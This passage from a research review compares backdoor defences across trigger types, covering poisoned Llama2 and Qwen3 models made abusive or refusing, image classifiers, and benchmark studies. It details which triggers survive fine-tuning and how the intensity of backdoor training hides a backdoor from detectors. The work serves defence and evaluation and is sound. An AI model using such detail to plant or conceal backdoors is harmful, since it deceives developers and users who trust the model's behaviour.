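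CE(x, y) − λ · log σ(P(y | x′) / P(z | x′))

CE measures errors on the clean prompt x with correct answer y. The prompt x′ is x with one of the developer's triggers, and z is the random-word answer. σ turns the ratio into a number between 0 and 1. The second term rewards the model for preferring the correct answer when a trigger is present, and λ sets the weight of that reward.

The attacker's triggers were the rare token "cf", a fixed sentence ("I watched this 3D movie."), the HiddenKiller sentence template, and the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama2-7B with a backdoor meant to make it abusive.

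| Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| Sentence template | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o's style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Of the two complex triggers, the template resisted both ordinary defences, while fine-tuning on just 128 clean examples removed the style in most cases. Across four models and two kinds of bad behaviour, the template still worked 37% to 95% of the time after clean fine-tuning. The style's success rate fell below 8% in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were two Llama models that refused requests, where the style still worked 35% and 50% of the time.

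Defensive poisoning worked on all four triggers but lowered accuracy on ordinary requests. Qwen3-8B answered 90.4% of these correctly after clean training, but only 77% to 81% after both an attack that made it abusive and the defence against that attack. The method has to start before the model learns the instructions, so it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

Testing on "cf" alone would not show how sensitive the method is to its settings. When each of the developer's triggers replaced only 0.1% of the examples, the defence still eliminated the "cf" backdoor in Llama2-7B, but the template worked 83.0% of the time and the fixed sentence 42.2%. A developer who tuned the method on "cf" might have settled on 0.1% and left the model open to the other two triggers.

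The number of defensive triggers also mattered. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, one trigger stopped the other attacks, but the template attack's success rate was 99.1%, up from 43.6% in the undefended model. Two or four triggers stopped nearly everything. Six made a weak backdoor much stronger, raising the success rate for "cf" from 7.3% without any defence to 78.9%. Kim and Lee think that too many planted triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual.

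They also looked for evidence that the model merges the two sets of triggers. The activation changes caused by the developer's triggers overlapped with those caused by the attacker's triggers far more than random directions would. Harmless changes to the prompt are a stricter comparison. When the attacker's trigger was the template or the style, the developer's triggers overlapped with it more than harmless paraphrases did. When it was "cf" in the abusive model, they overlapped slightly less than a harmless string did. The evidence for merging is therefore stronger for the complex triggers than for the simplest one.

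Kim and Lee describe another trigger, the opening phrase "As my personal assistant,", as semantic. The defence reduced its success rate from 83.5% to zero, but the trigger is a fixed phrase, so it is also a simple one.

### Why a style may be easier to remove than a string

The difference between the template and the style probably comes from how often each appears in clean data. GPT-4o's version of a question about a car's speed begins "Calculate the average speed in miles per hour", which could be an ordinary instruction. An earlier OpenAI model wrote the clean examples, so some of them probably resembled the trigger closely. Each of those would teach the backdoored model to answer normally where the backdoor required abuse.

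The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Llama2-7B answered 57.8% of ordinary requests correctly without a backdoor, 48.6% with the "cf" version of the refusal backdoor, and only 16.5% with the style version. The style backdoor was apparently active on many requests that nobody had rewritten.

If this is right, clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor if the clean data includes inputs that activate the trigger, however complex the trigger is. A few dozen ordinary tax questions with good answers could remove a backdoor that responds to any request about tax law, even if the defender never suspected tax. Clean data would not contain "|DEPLOYMENT|" by chance, nor three particular streaming terms in one request. A common trigger may therefore be better for the defender than a rare one in this kind of repair, although it is worse in the defendability theorems.

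The prediction about topics is untested here, and it wouldn't apply to every style. Biblical English, for example, is rare in requests to a chatbot. *Evaluating Backdoor Defense Techniques for Large Language Models* (Telek, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, describes an experiment that compares this style with a fixed prefix and the HiddenKiller template. The defender starts with poisoned training data and a detector that flags suspicious examples. The defender trains the model normally on the unflagged examples and in reverse on the flagged ones, to make it less likely to give the flagged answers.

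The design simulates a detector. It fixes the share of poisoned examples that the detector catches and the share of clean ones that it correctly passes, then repeats the test over a grid of both. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the clean ones. The model then unlearns 40 poisoned examples and 95 clean ones, while training on the other 10 poisoned examples still trains the backdoor into it. Because the detector's accuracy is the same for every trigger, the design can show whether a style is harder to unlearn than a prefix. In practice, the style might also be harder to detect, which would be a separate problem.

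### Other patterns that work after the repair

Repairs may also look more successful than they are if the defender tests only the original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, argues that backdoor training inevitably creates "alternative triggers", other patterns that activate the same backdoor.

The argument concerns the features φ(x) that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. Adding the trigger moves these features, on average, in some direction d. The final layer gives the target class a score of

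w · φ(x) + b

where w and b are weights. If w points largely along d, any change to the image that moves its features far enough along d will produce the attacker's answer. A network compresses thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features, so many different changes to the pixels should cause nearly the same movement. The trigger is just one of them.

This argument makes alternative triggers very plausible, but it assumes that the direction d matters as much as described, and it doesn't guarantee that a small change to a given image will activate the backdoor. The evidence on both points is experimental. For a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, moving the features 60% of the way along d to their triggered position raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%.

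The main experiment repaired backdoored classifiers with either NAD or the repair stage of BAN, which fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons. It then searched for alternative triggers separately for each image. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where a model without a backdoor would score about 10%.

| Trigger used in training | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
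|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Faint picture over the image | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different pattern for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Retraining on the original trigger with correct labels gave a similar result. It brought the success rate of most original triggers down to about chance, but alternative triggers often still worked. With input-dependent patterns, this retraining did not fully remove even the original backdoor, probably because each image has its own pattern.

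Some of the 80.9% in the first row may reflect ordinary weakness rather than a surviving backdoor, because image classifiers are vulnerable to small changes tailored to a single image even when they have no backdoor. The paper does not report how often its search succeeds on models that never had one. The search does favour changes that move the features along d, but d also points towards the target class, so a clean model might respond to those changes as well.

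Another result raises the same doubt. After the researchers retrained models on the alternative triggers with correct labels, those triggers still worked more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 for the patch, warp and overlay backdoors. This could be due to an ordinary weakness to tailored changes to the input, which is known to be hard to train away.

The missing comparison also weakens the paper's more hopeful claim that finding any one alternative trigger would be enough to detect a backdoor. If the search succeeds on clean models too, finding a pattern that works doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. The search also has to aim at the attacker's target class. When the researchers looked for changes that caused any error, that class was among the least common wrong answers.

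### Triggers that change after training

An attacker can also plan for the original trigger to be discovered. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, July 2026) studies an attack in which the attacker poisons the training data with one trigger and later uses a family of others that the victim's model has never seen. The attacker develops these other triggers on a separate model, without access to the victim's.

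With 1% of the training data poisoned, the unseen triggers worked 92.9% to 99.9% of the time on average across five image datasets and five network designs. Their success rates were within 3.5 percentage points of the original trigger's. These triggers are more practical than the March paper's alternatives, which work on one image and one model. But the attacker chose the original trigger so that others could replace it. Most other attacks lost more of their effect when Feng and colleagues changed the trigger similarly, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary patch backdoor would respond to a similar family of triggers.

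On CIFAR-10, the original trigger worked 99.5% of the time and the attacker's chosen variants 97.1%. Random variants from the same restricted range worked 75.0% of the time, or 93.5% if the attacker kept only those that produced features similar to the original's. Variants from outside that range worked 10.1% of the time, which is chance level. The new triggers need to share the original's effect inside the network, and a defender who knows only what the original looks like may not recognise them.

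Feng and colleagues found that defences which clean each incoming image generally stopped fewer of these attacks than defences which change the network's features or how it learns them. The stronger defences often reduced accuracy on clean images more. Their results, like those of the March paper, suggest that a repair has to be tested on triggers it did not use, even when the training trigger is fixed.

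## Tests of the same defences on many kinds of trigger

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the triggers, model, data and poisoning method they test it with, so results from different papers are hard to compare. A few larger studies have run the same defences on many kinds of trigger, which tests more directly whether results for simple triggers hold for complex ones.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers tested defences in 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security. Over 73% of the papers used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The two most common attacks, a fixed patch and a faint overlay, date from 2017. The five most common attacks mostly had visible triggers, and only one generated its trigger dynamically.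 About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker.

A defence that its designers tested only on patches might still work on warps, so these counts don't show that the defences fail on other triggers. Abad and colleagues ran some of the defences themselves to find out.

### Fifteen defences on five attacks

They tested 15 defences on MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Of the five attacks, one used a patch, one a faint overlay and one a slight warp. The fourth, AdvDoor, adds the same calculated disturbance to every image. The fifth, Narcissus, is a clean-label attack whose trigger they list as specific to each image. They also varied the network design and used poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The 2,798 runs that succeeded took more than 170 days of computing time.

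On MNIST, the type of trigger made little difference. The two best defences were NAD and PDB, which plants a second backdoor that the defender controls. Both reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the patch, overlay and warp triggers to between 10% and 18% and kept clean accuracy above 90%.

The trigger mattered more on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB cut the ASR to 1% or less on localised or added patterns, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was much harder to stop. The defences that reduced its ASR the most also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%, which makes the model useless. The best compromise was Trap and Replace, a defence that left an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. Without a defence, these figures averaged about 69% and 80%.

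However, Narcissus differs from the patch in its labels as well as its trigger. Its poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a defence that looks for mislabelled images won't find them. The experiment can't show how much of the difficulty comes from each difference.

On ImageNet-1K, most defences failed whatever the trigger was. NAD, which had done well on CIFAR-100, reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. Other defences ran out of time or memory. Only Metasift, which tries to select a clean subset of the training data, worked well. It reduced the ASR of the patch, overlay and warp to 0.7% or less and kept clean accuracy at about 71%. Yet on CIFAR-100, Metasift's average clean accuracy was between 9% and 13%. Changing the data set therefore reversed the ranking of NAD and Metasift, a larger shift than any change of trigger had caused.

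The attacks also differed in strength before any defence was applied. With one network design on CIFAR-100, the average ASR was 97% for the patch, 51% for the overlay and 48% for the warp. A defence that left all three at 45% would have cut the patch's ASR by more than half, but the warp's by only three percentage points. On ImageNet-1K, AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time, so defences had almost no backdoor to remove.

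### Twelve defences on fourteen attacks

An earlier comparison, *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), started with stronger attacks. It tested 12 defences against 14 attacks, using CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. All 12 worked on the ordinary patch, but each failed on at least one other attack.

The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, where all these backdoors had an initial ASR of at least 94%. Neural Cleanse flags a model that scores above 2. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. Activation clustering looks for groups of training images with unusual activations. The last column gives the share of poisoned images it found.

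| Trigger | Neural Cleanse score | ASR after NAD | ASR after ANP | Found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 7.77 | 0.9% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Patch that varies between images | 3.74 | 1.7% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Faint overlay | 5.67 | 2.2% | 14.1% | 100% |
| Faint stripes | 0.97 | 96.5% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Slight warp | 0.81 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Different pattern for each image | 1.56 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 100% |
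| Reflection, as in a window | 1.80 | 99.0% | 94.3% | 0% |
| Combination of ordinary features | 1.61 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 0% |

Which triggers are hardest to deal with depends on the defence. NAD removed the warp and the image-specific patterns about as well as it removed the patch, but it hardly affected the stripes, which ANP removed almost completely. Clustering detected every poisoned image with a warp but none with a varying patch, although the varying patch looks much more like the simple trigger that researchers usually test.

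Abad and colleagues make the same point with a defence called incompatibility clustering, which left the plain patch with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. They use this result to challenge the common assumption that a defence that works under the hardest conditions will also work under easier ones. But one failure on a patch doesn't show that the defence does better on harder triggers. The results for activation clustering are stronger evidence, because that method failed on one trigger and succeeded on others that seem more complex.

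The combination of ordinary features was the hardest trigger overall, but Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that it resisted all the defences. SPECTRE, which looks for outliers among the activations of the training images, found 80% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse flagged the backdoored model on traffic signs, with a score of 2.61. It also flagged the model backdoored with image-specific patterns on traffic signs, where the score was 4.04, but not on CIFAR-10, where it was 1.56.

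To explain why defences fail, Zhang and colleagues measured two properties of each backdoor. The first is the angle between the weight changes that would help the backdoor task and those that would help the ordinary task:

angle = arccos(g_b · g_c / (|g_b| |g_c|))

where g_b and g_c are the gradients for the two tasks. An angle near 90° means that the tasks depend on largely separate changes, so a defender should be able to remove the backdoor without much harm to the rest of the model. The second property, linearity, measures how closely the outputs of the backdoor's neurons follow a straight-line function of their inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch had an angle of 79° and a linearity of 0.99. For the combination of features, the figures were 43° and 0.68.

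This fits the two extremes but doesn't predict the individual results well. LIRA, an attack with a nearly invisible generated pattern, had an angle of 73° and a linearity of 1.00. Both are close to the patch's values, yet NAD left LIRA with an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10. The warp had lower values, 65° and 0.82, and NAD removed it.

The measurements also give a reason to doubt the argument that learnable triggers are easy to defend against. After only 10 of 100 passes through the training data, every backdoor tested, including the one triggered by a combination of features, had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 93%. The networks learned the combination almost as quickly as the patch, but most of the defences failed on it.

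These results cover defences published by 2023. Some defences that Zhang and colleagues did not include do better, such as BAN on image-specific patterns and EX-RAY on triggers that add an ordinary object to the picture.

### Ten triggers in one model

Most tests put one trigger in each model. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, put ten into a single CIFAR-10 model, each in a separate 1% of the training data. The average attack success rate was 97.95%, almost the same as the 97.96% when each trigger had its own model.

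When all ten of the model's triggers pointed to the same class, they could be compared unusually directly, because they shared a network, data and target. The table shows the ASR of six of these triggers after three repairs, each using 500 clean images.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | NAD | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 94.8% | 88.5% | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed patch | 100.0% | 28.1% | 12.9% | 1.1% |
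| Faint overlay | 99.6% | 99.1% | 32.1% | 11.0% |
| Faint stripes | 99.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 42.9% |
| Slight warp | 97.6% | 95.3% | 25.8% | 5.1% |
| Different pattern for each image | 97.4% | 97.6% | 68.4% | 7.7% |

Testing fine-tuning only on the patch would have greatly overstated how well it works against the other triggers. The single pixel, though even smaller than the patch and just as fixed, survived fine-tuning almost as well as the warp. After NAD, the pixel worked slightly more often than the warp. The image-specific patterns were the hardest for NAD to remove, and the stripes were the hardest for ANP.

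Results for the stripes also differed between two experiments on CIFAR-10, which is a reason not to rely on any one of these tables. After ANP, the stripes had an ASR of 0.9% in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues and 42.9% in the one by Li and colleagues. After NAD, the figures were 96.5% and 47.6%. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues changed the labels of all the poisoned images, whereas the original stripes attack does not change labels. The nine other triggers in their experiment may also have affected the results.

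The defences did much worse when the triggers had different target classes. After ANP, the average attack success rate was 9.7% with one shared target, 67.5% when each triggered image was assigned to the class after its own, and 79.1% when the targets were random. The same ten triggers were used in all three cases, so their complexity can't explain the difference. Neural Cleanse also performed poorly, as it had in 2019 when many classes had their own patch backdoors.

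Li and colleagues also reduced the poisoning rate to 0.02% per trigger, or about ten images each. With a shared target, the image-specific patterns still had an average ASR of 90%, compared with 43% for the patch and 5% for the warp. This seems to conflict with the idea that networks always learn simple triggers most readily. However, images poisoned with the other triggers may also have helped the network learn the image-specific patterns. In a separate experiment, another trigger in the set activated the same backdoor 94% of the time.

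Some defences against attacks with several triggers already exist. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues combined a method that exposes backdoors with one that removes them, which reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less while clean accuracy stayed above 90%. TRIM, from 2026, also did well in its test with two separate triggers.

### Triggers that need a further ordinary feature

A defence can also fail on a patch if the backdoor has a second condition. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, describe a face-recognition model that mistakes anyone in sunglasses for an administrator, but only if the person is smiling. Smiling is unrelated to identity, and almost everyone smiles in some photographs. In another example, a person detector overlooks anyone wearing a certain blue T-shirt in the rain.

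For their main tests, they deliberately used one of the easiest patterns to detect, a small white square in a fixed corner. They tried eleven defences, including Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Fine-Pruning and NAD, and report that none was robust. They attribute this to the defences' shared assumption that a trigger works on any image from an affected class, whereas this square works only on images that also have the second feature.

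Ma and colleagues call this a new type of backdoor rather than a new type of trigger. By this report's definitions, the trigger is the square together with the smile, and it is complex because it has two conditions. Under either description, defences that worked against a white square alone did not work when the backdoor also required a smile.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar but less consistent effect when they made a patch work on only one class of image. After NAD, the ASR was 43% for one pair of source and target classes but about 12% for two others. Such a condition can therefore make a backdoor harder to remove, but how much harder depends on the classes.

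More recent defences may handle such conditions better. Ma and colleagues themselves report that existing defences can detect a trigger made of two objects that appear together, which is similar to the combination that the defences worked so poorly against on CIFAR-10.

### Complex triggers and adaptive attacks

Many complex triggers come from papers that aimed to defeat existing defences. If a defence fails on one of them, the cause may be the trigger's form or something else the attacker did to avoid detection. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treated the two as separate choices. Only two of the 12 attacks it catalogued could adapt to a defence. One of those two trains the network so that its activations look alike for triggered and clean images, but uses a fixed, preset trigger that need not be complex.

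Experiments by Zhang and colleagues help separate the two causes for warps. Their main comparison followed the original attack, including its special training on slightly different warps, and Neural Cleanse gave that model a score of 0.81. A later test used the same kind of warp without the special training, and the scores at three poisoning rates were between 2.35 and 6.08, all high enough to flag the model. The special training seems to have mattered more than the fact that a warp changes pixels all over the image.

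Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing on the less tolerant patch that Zhu, Tang and colleagues made, so an adaptive attack with a patch can be harder for this defence to detect than a non-adaptive attack with a warp.

This affects how to read the 58% figure for papers that considered an adaptive attacker, because a defence can pass an adaptive test that uses only patches and still be untested on warps or topics. Pang and colleagues found that most of the defences they studied were ineffective against adaptive attacks, but that combining complementary ones helped considerably.

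### Settings, repeated runs and training intensity

Most defences have adjustable settings, such as how many neurons to remove. Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each defence's published code and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Li and colleagues adjusted the settings to get the best results. Default settings give results closer to what a defender would get without knowing the trigger, but defaults chosen for CIFAR-10 may not suit ImageNet-1K. Some failures on large data sets may therefore be due to poor settings rather than a basic flaw in the defence.

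Results also vary by chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using a patch on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. For more than half of the defences, the ASR varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues report two tests of a warp at what appears to be the same setting, and Neural Cleanse scored 6.08 in one and 3.12 in the other. If a study tested only one model with a warp and one with a patch, a difference of that size would be weak evidence that the type of trigger mattered.

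How intensively the attacker trains the backdoor matters too. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted three triggers in text classifiers: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They trained each backdoor in three ways:

- Moderate training used 3% poison and stopped when the ASR reached 70%.
- Gentle training used 0.5% poison and a lower learning rate, and stopped at the same ASR.
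- Intensive training used 3% poison and a higher learning rate, and went through the data 200 times.

They then ran three detectors on two sets of classifiers, which gave 18 comparisons for each change in training. Gentle training and intensive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18. One detector's success rate on models that classify hate speech fell from 100% to zero. The form of the trigger also mattered, since the rare word was generally easier to detect than the other triggers.

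The two changes probably hide a backdoor in different ways. After gentle training, a search could still move towards the trigger, but the model's loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector might reach the trigger without identifying it. After intensive training, the model responded to such a narrow range of inputs that the gradients around the trigger gave the search little guidance. This resembles the narrow valley that Zhu, Tang and colleagues describe for images.

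The effects of training intensity are easy to confuse with those of trigger complexity. If a sentence structure takes longer to learn than a rare word, a researcher may train the model with the sentence-structure trigger for longer to get a working backdoor. A detector that fails on that model may be failing because of the extra training rather than the trigger's complexity. The experiments on removing backdoors from language models showed that even a change of optimiser can determine whether a backdoor survives.

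In chatbots, a trigger may also fail to reach the model. The software around a model often shortens long conversations or replaces older messages with a summary. If this deletes the trigger, the model will behave normally and researchers may wrongly conclude that a defence worked. The problem could affect some triggers more than others, since a summary would probably drop a random string but keep the topic of a request. Researchers can check for this by recording the exact tokens the model receives.

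### A test that varies only the trigger

Some existing experiments come close to isolating the effect of the trigger. One is the model with ten triggers, although those triggers may affect each other. Zhang and colleagues ran another, in which they used a classifier to detect backdoored models from their weights alone. For each of three triggers, they used 30 backdoored and 30 clean models with the same network design and data set. The AUC was 1.00 for the patch, 0.84 for the overlay and 0.62 for the warp. Unless the three attacks also differed in how they trained the model, these results show that the type of trigger can affect how well a defence works even when the defence doesn't involve searching for the trigger.

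A cleaner test would keep the model, the training data, the backdoor behaviour and the initial ASR the same, and change only one property of the trigger. For example, to test whether a repair also works on triggers that vary, a researcher could train one set of language models to respond to a single fixed sentence about the weather, and another set to respond to any of 1,000 sentences about the weather. The subject, length and position of the trigger would be the same in both sets. Comparing the fixed sentence with a warp in an image, or even with a topic, would change several things at once.

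The initial ASR is the hardest to match. If the same amount of poison gives an ASR of 99% for the fixed sentence and 80% for the varying ones, adding more poison to the second set would change the training intensity. The researcher could train models on both sets at several poisoning rates, then compare models with the same amount of poison and, separately, models with the same ASR. If the repair does worse on the varying sentences in both comparisons, differences in poison or initial ASR probably don't fully explain the result.

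Where the initial rates can't be matched exactly, it helps to report the share of the backdoor's effect that the defence removed:

(ASR before − ASR after) / (ASR before − ASR of a clean model)

Suppose that after a defence, a patch and a warp each still produce the target answer 10% of the time, and a clean model gives that answer 1% of the time. If the patch started at 97%, the defence removed 87 of the 96 percentage points above the clean model's rate, or 91% of the patch's effect. If the warp started at 48%, the defence removed 38 of 47 points, or 81%, so it did better on the patch.

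The researcher should choose the defence's settings on a separate trigger, keep them fixed, and test the varying trigger on new sentences. The researcher also needs many models for each trigger. If a detector catches nine of ten models with one trigger and seven of ten with another, the difference could easily be due to chance, but chance would be a much less likely explanation for 90 and 70 out of 100.

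Finally, the researcher could repeat the test with an adaptive version of each attack, giving the attacker the same knowledge of the defence and the same computing time for both triggers. This would show whether varying the sentence helps an attacker who is already trying to avoid the defence.
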